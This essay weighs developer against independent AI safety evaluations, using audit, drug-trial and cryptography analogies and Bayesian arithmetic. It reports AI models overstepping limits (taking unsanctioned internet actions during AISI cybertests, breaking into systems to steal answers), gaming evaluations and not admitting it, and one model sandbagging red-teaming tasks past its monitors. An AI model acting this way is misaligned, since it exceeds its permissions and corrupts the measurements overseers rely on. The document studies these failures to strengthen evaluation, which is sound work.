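Developers can also disclose failures that outside attackers would have little chance of finding. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons help had been off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported that there were 133 million such conversations. Members of the public who attacked the ordinary product during that period would not have discovered the gap, because the filters were on for them.

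Outside testers have also had accidents. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, the UK's AISI ran two cybersecurity challenges on models without their usual filters. It deliberately gave them internet access, as it normally did. According to AISI's incident report, its security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on July 28, and staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) gives a total of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. None of the attacks succeeded, and AISI knew of no real harm.

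Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside an independent report by AISI. In this case the outsider had found the problem and published it first, and the developer then examined the model's behavior in more detail.

### Models that cheat on tests

Many safety claims depend on measurements of what a model can do. If METR judges that Anthropic's models pose little risk because they aren't capable enough, that judgment depends on accurate measurements of their capabilities. AISI found in July 2026 that models often try to cheat on such measurements. It defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that breaks the task's rules or falls outside the task's scope.

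AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. A second language model read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that weren't part of the exercise, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. All five models, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because the second model misses some attempts.

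More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which led AISI to suspect that training methods matter more than capability. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable because they did not consistently admit it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

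A setup mistake made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI's defenses held, but a tester with weaker defenses might have recorded a success.

Cheating by a model during testing can distort a safety claim in either direction. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks without cheating and gets credit for another 14 by cheating. Its score of 54 makes it look more dangerous than it is. If a tester instead marks every cheated run as a failure, the score is 40, which makes the model look less dangerous than it is if it could have solved some of those 14 tasks without cheating. In a test of good behavior, such as whether a model stays within its instructions, a successful cheat would usually make the model look safer.

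A model can cheat on a test whether the developer or an outsider runs it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no cheating that it missed in its published results, though it can't rule this out. It notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement between an outside result and a developer's own is weaker evidence if the model could have cheated on both tests in the same way.

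### Rivals test each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which limited false answers but made the models less useful.

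Each company had experts, its own tests and a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models. But neither set out to check a specific claim the other had published, so the exercise compared their models without showing how accurate either company's safety claims were. The models tested are also long out of date.

### What developers have promised to let others check

Reviews like these depend on developers' cooperation. A company that intended to have others repeat its safety tests could commit to this in its safety framework, its policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

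Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so the gap is largely due to companies not adopting practices that already exist. Checks on a company's own decisions were especially scarce. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, a much smaller step than letting outsiders repeat the tests.

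Many commitments were also too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step, or would take it "as appropriate". This could matter legally in California, where large developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, because such vague commitments are hard to violate.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Anthropic, for example, has since begun working much more closely with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

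### Six cases

Only six of these cases match a developer's published claim with an outsider's judgment of the same claim closely enough to compare them.

| Developer's claim | Outsider's access | Verdict | What the outsider disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025: very low sabotage risk | Unredacted report, internal review, interviews | Agreed | Not the conclusion |
| Anthropic, February 2026: very low sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Main disagreement over the alignment assessment | Supporting argument |
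| Anthropic, February 2026: very low risk from automated research | Report and some nonpublic evidence | Not adequately supported | Supporting argument |
| Anthropic, August 2026: low misalignment risk | Internal report only | Tended to agree | Supporting argument and evidence |
| Anthropic, August 2026: low risk from automated research | Private report and extensive data | Agreed | Whether models had crossed the warning threshold |
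| OpenAI, July 2026: agents broke in to steal answers | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Break-in confirmed | Motive |

A failure rate calculated from this table would mean very little because it would depend on what counts as failure. For Anthropic's five claims, the rate would be zero if only a rejected conclusion counts, and at least four in five if a serious dispute about the argument, the evidence or a related claim counts. Image defenses had the same problem, but readers could at least compare their shortfalls in percentage points, and no similar scale exists for arguments about risk.

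The five Anthropic cases aren't independent of one another either. METR was the reviewer every time, two of the reviews concern Opus 4.6, and another two cover sections of the same August report. Companies that never open their reports to a reviewer don't appear. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but it assesses the risk from AI agents inside those companies and doesn't grade claims they had already published.

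Events won't soon show whether most of these claims are true. If a catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening in a given year, it still probably wouldn't happen that year, and a developer who had estimated the chance at 0.1% would appear to have been right.

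## How much difference an independent tester makes

When a developer's claim can't be checked against real events, readers have to rely on whoever tested it. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety results depend on who runs the test, with everything else held the same. The outsiders who retested AI defenses usually attacked harder than the designers had, so their results mix the effect of independence with that of skill and effort. Other fields have better measurements of how much independence matters.

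### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. An audit firm can't serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the state regulator can disqualify auditors who file inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, the most common kind.

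Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly picked about half of the factories for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, not from the factory.
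- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of them, without telling the auditors.

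Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors had apparently made up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group inflate the average reduction. When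 Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. The same firms told the truth more often when the factory did not choose or pay them and someone checked their work.

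Every auditor in the experiment was an outsider, including those who made up readings. The experiment therefore compares two ways of organizing outside tests, one of which was nearly useless, rather than outside tests with self-reports. Because the four changes were tested as a package, Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

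The 80% figure shouldn't be applied to AI. Regulators, factories and auditors in Gujarat all agreed that the old reports were unreliable, but there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. The regulator could also act on a bad report, and in the year before the study it had cut off utilities to about one factory in ten. An AI company that gets a critical review usually faces only embarrassment. The comparison works best for tests that a second team can repeat, such as a set of jailbreak attempts, and worst for a judgment that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which nobody can check by repeating a measurement.

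### Who pays for a drug trial

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, draws on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It reports risk ratios, which are the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

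| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favor the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

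If 50 in every 100 non-industry studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in every 100 industry studies did. Cochrane rates the evidence for that ratio as moderate quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low quality. The interval for harms is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from it.

Industry studies did as well as other studies on randomization and follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives the treatment. Cochrane concludes that the biases covered by standard checklists can't explain the favorable results.

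One possible explanation is that sponsors make the important choices before a trial starts. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, and even a perfectly run trial will then make the drug look good. This would resemble the most common problem with tests of AI defenses, where the designers carefully ran an attack that was unlikely to succeed. A more innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for trials of products they already have reason to believe in. The review can't separate these explanations because sponsors weren't assigned to studies at random.

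Even partial outside funding is associated with less favorable results. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so these high rates don't apply to trials in general.

Sponsorship seems to affect results less in medicine than the retests of AI defenses might suggest. That could be because drug companies work under trial rules that AI developers don't have. Independent medical researchers also aren't usually trying to make a drug fail, whereas people who retest an AI defense are trying to break it.

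### Codes that anyone may attack

Cryptographers choose between proposed systems partly by attacking them. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST published 69 proposals for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, and anyone could try to break them. In *Crypto horror stories*, Bernstein and Lange (2020) count attacks on eight of the 69 by the end of 2017.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed all 69 proposals until November 2023. He counted a proposal as broken if researchers had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher that NIST had set as the minimum. He counted unclear cases as unbroken, so the true failure rates could be higher.

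| Group | Proposals | Broken by November 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and kept by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, and dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Most of the people who wrote these proposals were specialists who knew that others would attack their work, but nearly half of the proposals failed. Attackers broke 21 in the first round, which ended in January 2019. Those were about two thirds of the failures known by late 2023. Surviving the first round was therefore some evidence of security, but a quarter of the survivors failed later.

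Some encryption schemes have failed badly. SIKE survived into the fourth round of NIST's process for choosing post-quantum encryption standards. A few weeks after NIST advanced it, researchers published an attack that broke a version of it in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

The proposals that NIST kept did worse than the ones it dropped. If it had picked 28 of the 48 at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of keeping ten or more of the twelve faulty ones. However, a single line of attack broke four of the ten, so bad luck is more plausible than the 4% figure implies. Bernstein also suggests that NIST may have cared too much about speed, or that attackers concentrated on the proposals it had kept. If attackers did concentrate on those, a famous AI model could likewise have more recorded breaks than an obscure one without being weaker.

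Bernstein isn't neutral, since he co-designed several of the proposals and has long criticized NIST's process, but he names the attack behind every break he counts. He also helped break at least four of the other proposals. Rivals like him have a strong motive to find flaws, which can make them more useful than testers with no stake, because other people can check whether an attack works.

The cryptographic record is fairly comparable to that of published AI defenses with available code, but much less so to that of commercial chatbots. A cryptographic proposal is a fixed public document with an exact security target, while a company can change its chatbot's filters at any time, keeps the details secret and rarely promises a measurable level of protection. "Broken" also has a different meaning in cryptography. Researchers demonstrated about 20 of the 33 attacks, but the others rest on estimates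 of the computation required, and some of those would still need far too much to run.

### What outside AI testers don't get to see

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and public products. A tester with only this access can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but can't find out exactly how the developer ran its own evaluations, or whether it toned down or withheld bad results.

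Some developers grant more access, but usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence when such an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. Each of these can change the result even if nobody falsifies anything. For example, scheduling a test for the week before a launch leaves the assessor little time to find weaknesses, and a test limited to chemical weapons will miss weaknesses involving cyberattacks.

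Testing just before release also comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who saw only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Companies use new models internally before release, sometimes for a long time, and a misaligned model could do damage then. Much of the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which would make its behavior in the test a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

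Apollo has a stake in this, since it evaluates models for a living and is working towards a permanent role inside AI companies. But OpenAI itself reports that the break-in happened during a test of models under development, so Apollo seems to be right on this point.

Testers who work without a company's permission avoid its contracts, but the company can suspend their accounts, and they may worry about being sued. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend safe harbors, which are legal protections for people who test systems in good faith. The report sums up its approach as "trust but verify" and describes the industry as systematically opaque in key areas, including safety practices and testing before release. A safe harbor would let more people attack public products, but it would not give them internal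 documents.

### Friends, fees and shared offices

Anthropic and OpenAI began expanding their work with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and the evaluators also came under scrutiny. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports for NPR that many questions surrounded the state of the science and the field's independence.

METR attracted much of the criticism because it had reviewed so many of Anthropic's claims. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues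 that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. METR relies on the company it is reviewing for access and lacks the legal powers of the bank supervisors whom Anthropic's chief executive had cited as a precedent.

Social ties are harder to assess because they could bias a reviewer in either direction. People go easy on their friends, but someone from effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into preventing AI catastrophes, might be too quick to see danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their ties to that movement. METR is clearly willing to criticize, since it has rejected the argument for one of Anthropic's claims, though it has accepted the conclusions of several others. We can't tell from that record what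 a reviewer with no ties would have written.

Overlapping backgrounds can also narrow what testers look for. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that companies' internal test teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals. Such a team may recognize a manipulative message at once but fail to see how a ten-year-old would take it. The paper presents this as a reason for outside testing, but that holds only if the outside testers have different backgrounds. An evaluator that recruits from the same universities and companies will probably share many of the same blind spots. The paper bases its argument on past incidents and does not compare what internal and outside teams found.

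### Proposals for better audits

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for every leading AI company to embed independent evaluators. Under its conditions, AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. The evaluator must keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and the nature of its access, and accept no payment that depends on its findings.

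The Gujarat experiment suggests the rule on payment may be too weak. An evaluator who gets the same fee whatever the report says still has a reason to please the company if the company decides whom to hire next year. Auditors in Gujarat gained from a reputation for leniency because factories could choose their auditors.

Brundage and colleagues go further and call for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The table compares their main proposals and the letter's rule on payment with what changed in Gujarat.

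| Change in Gujarat | Nearest proposal for AI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Standard terms to prevent shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Flat fee from a central fund | No payment that depends on findings; new payment models |
| Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings | A nonprofit body that audits the auditors |
| Pay linked to accuracy | Accreditation that an auditor can lose |

In each row, the Gujarat version is more specific, and it has been through an experiment. Nobody has yet tested the AI versions.

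Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance to distinguish light audits from thorough ones. Level 1 is the best practice as of early 2026, in which auditors still rely partly on what the company tells them. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

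The paper also recommends that each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change, because a company can change a model or its filters within days of an audit. Several contributors work for organizations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical obstacles well, and their employers would gain from more demand for audits.

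Companies have adopted parts of this voluntarily. Besides giving METR access similar to an employee's, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible partners doing valuable work, but thinks the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

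The public learns nothing just from knowing that an evaluator had access, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could spend three months inside a company and learn little because they asked the wrong questions or ran tests that every model passes. Readers need to know what the evaluator did with the access and what would have counted as a bad result.

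### The case for developers' own tests

Developers have advantages as testers because they can examine the model's internal activity, earlier versions, training data and records of how people use the product. Some safety questions are almost impossible to answer without this access. Outsiders could not have discovered the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors, for example, or searched its transcripts for more break-ins.

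Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build AI safety benchmarks. Those working in industry based product decisions on their own attack exercises, user logs and user feedback, which outsiders seldom see, rather than on published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. Five interviews can't establish what the industry does in general, but they suggest that the results a company publishes may be quite different from those it acts on.

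Larger testing budgets matter most for rare failures. If one attack in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, an outsider with the budget for 2,000 independent attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, while a developer who makes 100,000 is almost certain to see one. The outsider could therefore accurately report finding no failures even though the weakness exists.

Knowing the system also helps a tester. A developer knows which component it added in a hurry and which filter caused trouble last time, while an outsider may spend half the available time learning how the product works. Outsiders who retested research defenses had a similar problem when they rebuilt a defense from its description and got a step wrong.

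A developer can also fix the flaws it finds, while an outside tester can only report them and hope that someone acts. Until someone does, the report may help attackers. An internal team that finds and fixes 50 weaknesses does more to make the product safer than an outside team that publishes one.

For all these reasons, developers probably know more about their systems than anyone else, but they may not disclose everything they know. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies tend to design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. Academics who design defenses have a milder form of the same problem, since they may lose a publication if they break their own defense.

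### Independent and skilled

A tester's independence affects whether they will look hard for a flaw and report it, while their skill affects whether they will find it. A flaw becomes public only if both happen, so the two probabilities multiply. The table uses invented numbers. Its last column assumes that half of all systems have a serious flaw, that nobody reports a flaw that isn't there, and that nobody fixes one in the meantime.

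| Tester | Finds a flaw that exists | Publishes it if found | Flaw becomes public | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expert team | 90% | 30% | 27% | 42% |
| Independent beginner | 20% | 95% | 19% | 45% |
| Independent expert | 80% | 95% | 76% | 19% |

If *p* is the chance that an existing flaw becomes public, the last column is (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). Before any test, the chance of a flaw was 50%. A clean report from the developer's team lowers it only to 42%, even though this team is the best in the table at finding flaws, because it would often have kept quiet about a flaw it found. A clean report from the beginner lowers it slightly less, because the beginner would probably have missed the flaw. The independent expert finds fewer flaws than the developer's team, but only the expert's clean report should change a reader's mind very much.

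The calculation is unfair to a developer that quietly fixes the flaws it finds, because its clean report would be true more often than the table implies. Readers usually can't tell whether a developer has done this, though an outside team with access to the company's records might be able to.

Evaluations have failed both because the evaluator lacked independence and because the testing was weak. The auditors in Gujarat proved competent when the arrangements changed, but their reports under the old system were close to worthless. Ubicloud had no part in building DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its attacks were too weak to reveal how easily FAR.AI could jailbreak the same model.

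Who did the testing matters mainly when the result is reassuring, because readers must then trust the tester's honesty and ability. They need much less trust in either to believe that an attack succeeded. If a beginner finds a jailbreak that works, other people can run it and see for themselves. If a company reports that its own product failed, as Google did with Gemini, it has little reason to make the product look worse than it is.

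Outsiders also find it hard to judge a tester's skill. Reputation helps, and so does evidence that the same methods have broken other systems. A more direct check would be to plant a flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI company, or preferably a body that oversees auditors, could do the same by weakening one filter in a copy of the product and giving evaluators both versions without saying which is which. If the evaluators found nothing wrong with the weakened copy, a clean result on the real product would be poor evidence that it was safe.

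## How much weight each kind of report deserves

A test result supports a safety claim only if that result would have been less likely had the claim been false. Bayes' rule turns this idea into arithmetic. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the version that is easiest to use by hand:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader would give that the claim is true before seeing the test result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

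### What a pass is worth

Call a newly published defense sound if a skilled retest would find a shortfall of no more than 10 points, and unsound otherwise. Suppose that:

- The chance that the defense is sound is 25%. This is the middle of the range estimated earlier for new image defenses and the top of the range for language-model defenses.
- Sound defenses pass their designers' tests 95% of the time, and unsound ones 80% of the time.
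- Sound defenses also pass a skilled outside test 95% of the time, but unsound ones only 10% of the time.

The pass rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. The designers' pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds to 0.396 to 1. That is a chance of 28%. The outside pass has a ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and on its own raises the chance to 76%. If the two results are independent, both ratios apply:

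1/3 × 1.19 × 9.5 = 3.76, or a chance of 79%

Counting cases gives the same answers. Of 1,000 such defenses, 250 are sound and 750 are unsound. About 238 of the sound ones and 600 of the unsound ones pass their designers' tests, so 28% of the 838 that pass are sound. The outside test also passes about 238 sound defenses but only 75 unsound ones, so 76% of the 313 that pass it are sound.

Even the small rise from 25% to 28% is probably too large. The 25% comes from published defenses, and nearly all of those had already passed their designers' tests. Raising the estimate because a defense passed its designers' tests therefore counts the same evidence twice.

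The next table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | After designers' pass | After outside pass | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 28% | 76% | 79% |
| Prior chance of 10% | 12% | 51% | 56% |
| Prior chance of 50% | 54% | 90% | 92% |
| Designers' test passes 50% of unsound defenses | 39% | 76% | 86% |
| Outside test passes 30% of unsound defenses | 28% | 51% | 56% |
| Outside test passes 60% of unsound defenses | 28% | 35% | 39% |

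The outside result loses most of its value if the test is easy to pass. By the same formula, a designer's test that passed only 10% of unsound defenses would be worth as much as the outside test in the first row.

At the extreme, a test that every system passes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so passing it should not change anyone's mind. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a study of prompt injection, includes an example. On a selection of cases from an older benchmark, no attack succeeded against any of the systems tested, including a recent model with no defense. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense, 20% with MELON and 2.5% with CaMeL. A developer could have reported a perfect score for either defense on the old cases, but that score would not have helped a reader tell which defense worked.

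### When two testers miss the same flaw

Multiplying likelihood ratios from different tests is valid only if the results are independent given whether the defense is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that separate experiments usually meet this condition. Tests of AI systems may not meet it, because testers read the same papers, reuse the same attacks and often rely on the same models.

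Suppose 30% of unsound defenses have a flaw that neither the designers nor the outsiders would think to look for. Those defenses pass each test as often as sound ones do, 95% of the time. The other 70% pass at the original rates. An unsound defense then passes both tests with this probability:

0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.33

A sound defense passes both tests with probability 0.90, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.8. Two passes now raise the chance that a defense is sound to only 48%, compared with the earlier figure of 79%.

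More testers don't help much if they share the blind spot. A second outside pass raises the chance only from 48% to 52%, and no number of further passes can raise it above 53%. If the second outsider's mistakes were independent of everyone else's, that pass would raise the chance to 90%. After one good outside test, a second tester who uses a different method therefore tells a reader more than one who repeats the first test with more attempts.

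AI models that help with testing may give developers and outside testers the same blind spots. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI found its model had underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that its monitors had mostly missed this. If a developer and an outside team both used such a model to write attacks, both might get weak attacks and report a pass.

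A careful outside test can also miss whole classes of attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the method behind FAR.AI's price list, on which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had specified. To save money, they left out attacks that adjust to the target's answers, which made the test static in an important way. They acknowledge that adjusting attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models.

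The automatic grader also missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks in a sample that people had labeled. If its misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, too low to count as universal under FAR.AI's 75% rule. The misses probably weren't spread evenly, since the grader recorded many universal jailbreaks on the two weaker models. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it would be with a perfect grader.

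If half of the models that a determined attacker could break would pass this test, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, and a pass raises the chance that a model would withstand such an attacker from 25% to 39%. The comparison between the four models is much more reliable, because the test used the same attacks and grader for all of them.

### Bad news from the developer

A developer's report that its own system failed deserves far more weight than a report that it passed. Suppose designers publish a failed test for 10% of unsound defenses and 0.5% of sound ones. The second figure is low because designers who see a sound defense fail have good reason to look for a bug in their test before they publish. An unsound defense is then 20 times as likely as a sound one to produce a published failure, so a published failure lowers the chance that the defense is sound from 25% to under 2%. The designers'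 reported pass, with a ratio of 1.19, hardly changed that chance.

Designers rarely publish failures, but that doesn't weaken the evidence from the ones they do publish. If they published only a tenth as many, the figures would be 1% and 0.05%, and the ratio would still be 20. The evidence would be weaker if designers had a motive to report failures that didn't happen, but they seldom have one.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) contains a useful self-report of this kind. The paper proposes a defense for groups of AI agents that help with medical decisions and describes two sorts of attack on it. Attackers who knew how the defense worked wrote one attack against each of its steps, and these succeeded 3% to 14% of the time. An attacker who had not been told about the defense, but could rewrite a published attack up to five times after seeing the system's answers, succeeded 27% to 35% of the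 time.

A paper that reported only the first result could truthfully have said that its defense withstood attackers who knew everything about it. The second result is more believable because it makes the defense look worse. The attacker's success rate of 27% to 35% is probably a minimum, because those attacks have already worked and a stronger attacker might do better. The defense did help, since the same attacker succeeded 54% to 84% of the time without it.

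Some bad news benefits the people who publish it. A team that introduces a new defense benefits from showing that the old one failed, even if it built the old one too. When a company announces that it has repaired a weakness, its admission that the weakness existed is highly credible, but its claim that the repair works deserves no more credit than any other report of success.

### Discounting a number

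Subtracting the average shortfall from a claimed robust accuracy usually gives a wrong estimate of the true figure. Among the 25 comparable CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein retested, the average shortfall was 11.5 points, so a claim of 60% would become 48.5%. But most of the models lost only a few points, and the rest lost far more.

It is better to apply each shortfall in the set to the claim and count how many results are good enough for the purpose.

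| Robust accuracy the reader needs | Share of the 25 shortfalls that leave a 60% claim at or above it |
|---|---|
| 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 20% | 100% |

A buyer who needs 50% would reject the defense after subtracting the mean shortfall but accept it after subtracting the median of 4 points. Neither calculation gives the defense's chance of meeting the requirement, which is about 64%. That chance is nearly the same for any requirement between 40% and 55%, because few models had shortfalls that would put the defense in that range. For the same reason, asking the designers for a slightly larger safety margin would hardly help. The buyer needs to know which group the defense belongs to, which one good retest would usually show.

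The size of the claim also matters. Nine of the 25 models had reported figures above 55%, and five of those nine fell by more than 20 points. Of the 13 that had claimed between 35% and 55%, only one had a material shortfall. The three with the lowest claims all collapsed. For a claim of 60%, using the nine high claims as the closer comparison lowers the estimated chance of keeping at least 50% from 64% to 44%. With only nine models, the true figure could easily be either.

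The same approach works for language-model defenses, but with different figures. Given how those defenses did on retesting, a reader who sees a claim of 2% attack success should consider that attacks may actually succeed either a few percent of the time or most of the time, rather than assume a rate in between.

### From papers to companies

Most of this record comes from academic papers, but most people who need to judge a safety claim are evaluating a company's product. The record is relevant to companies to the extent that they test in the same way, and for the same reasons, as academics do.

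Researchers and companies have similar incentives, since a researcher whose defense fails may lose a publication and a company whose safeguards fail may have to delay a launch. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies check their own work has a poor history in other industries. Companies also use static tests, which rely on fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite examples from xAI and the Llama team alongside academic papers.

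There is also good reason to expect companies to do better, because they can pay for far more testing than a university group can. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public bug bounty, offering rewards for reported weaknesses. SC Media reports that it drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. By Anthropic's account, participants found no universal jailbreak and two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. One of Anthropic's system cards also covers outside red-teaming, tests with adaptive attackers and a live bounty for prompt injections, so not every company relies on static tests.

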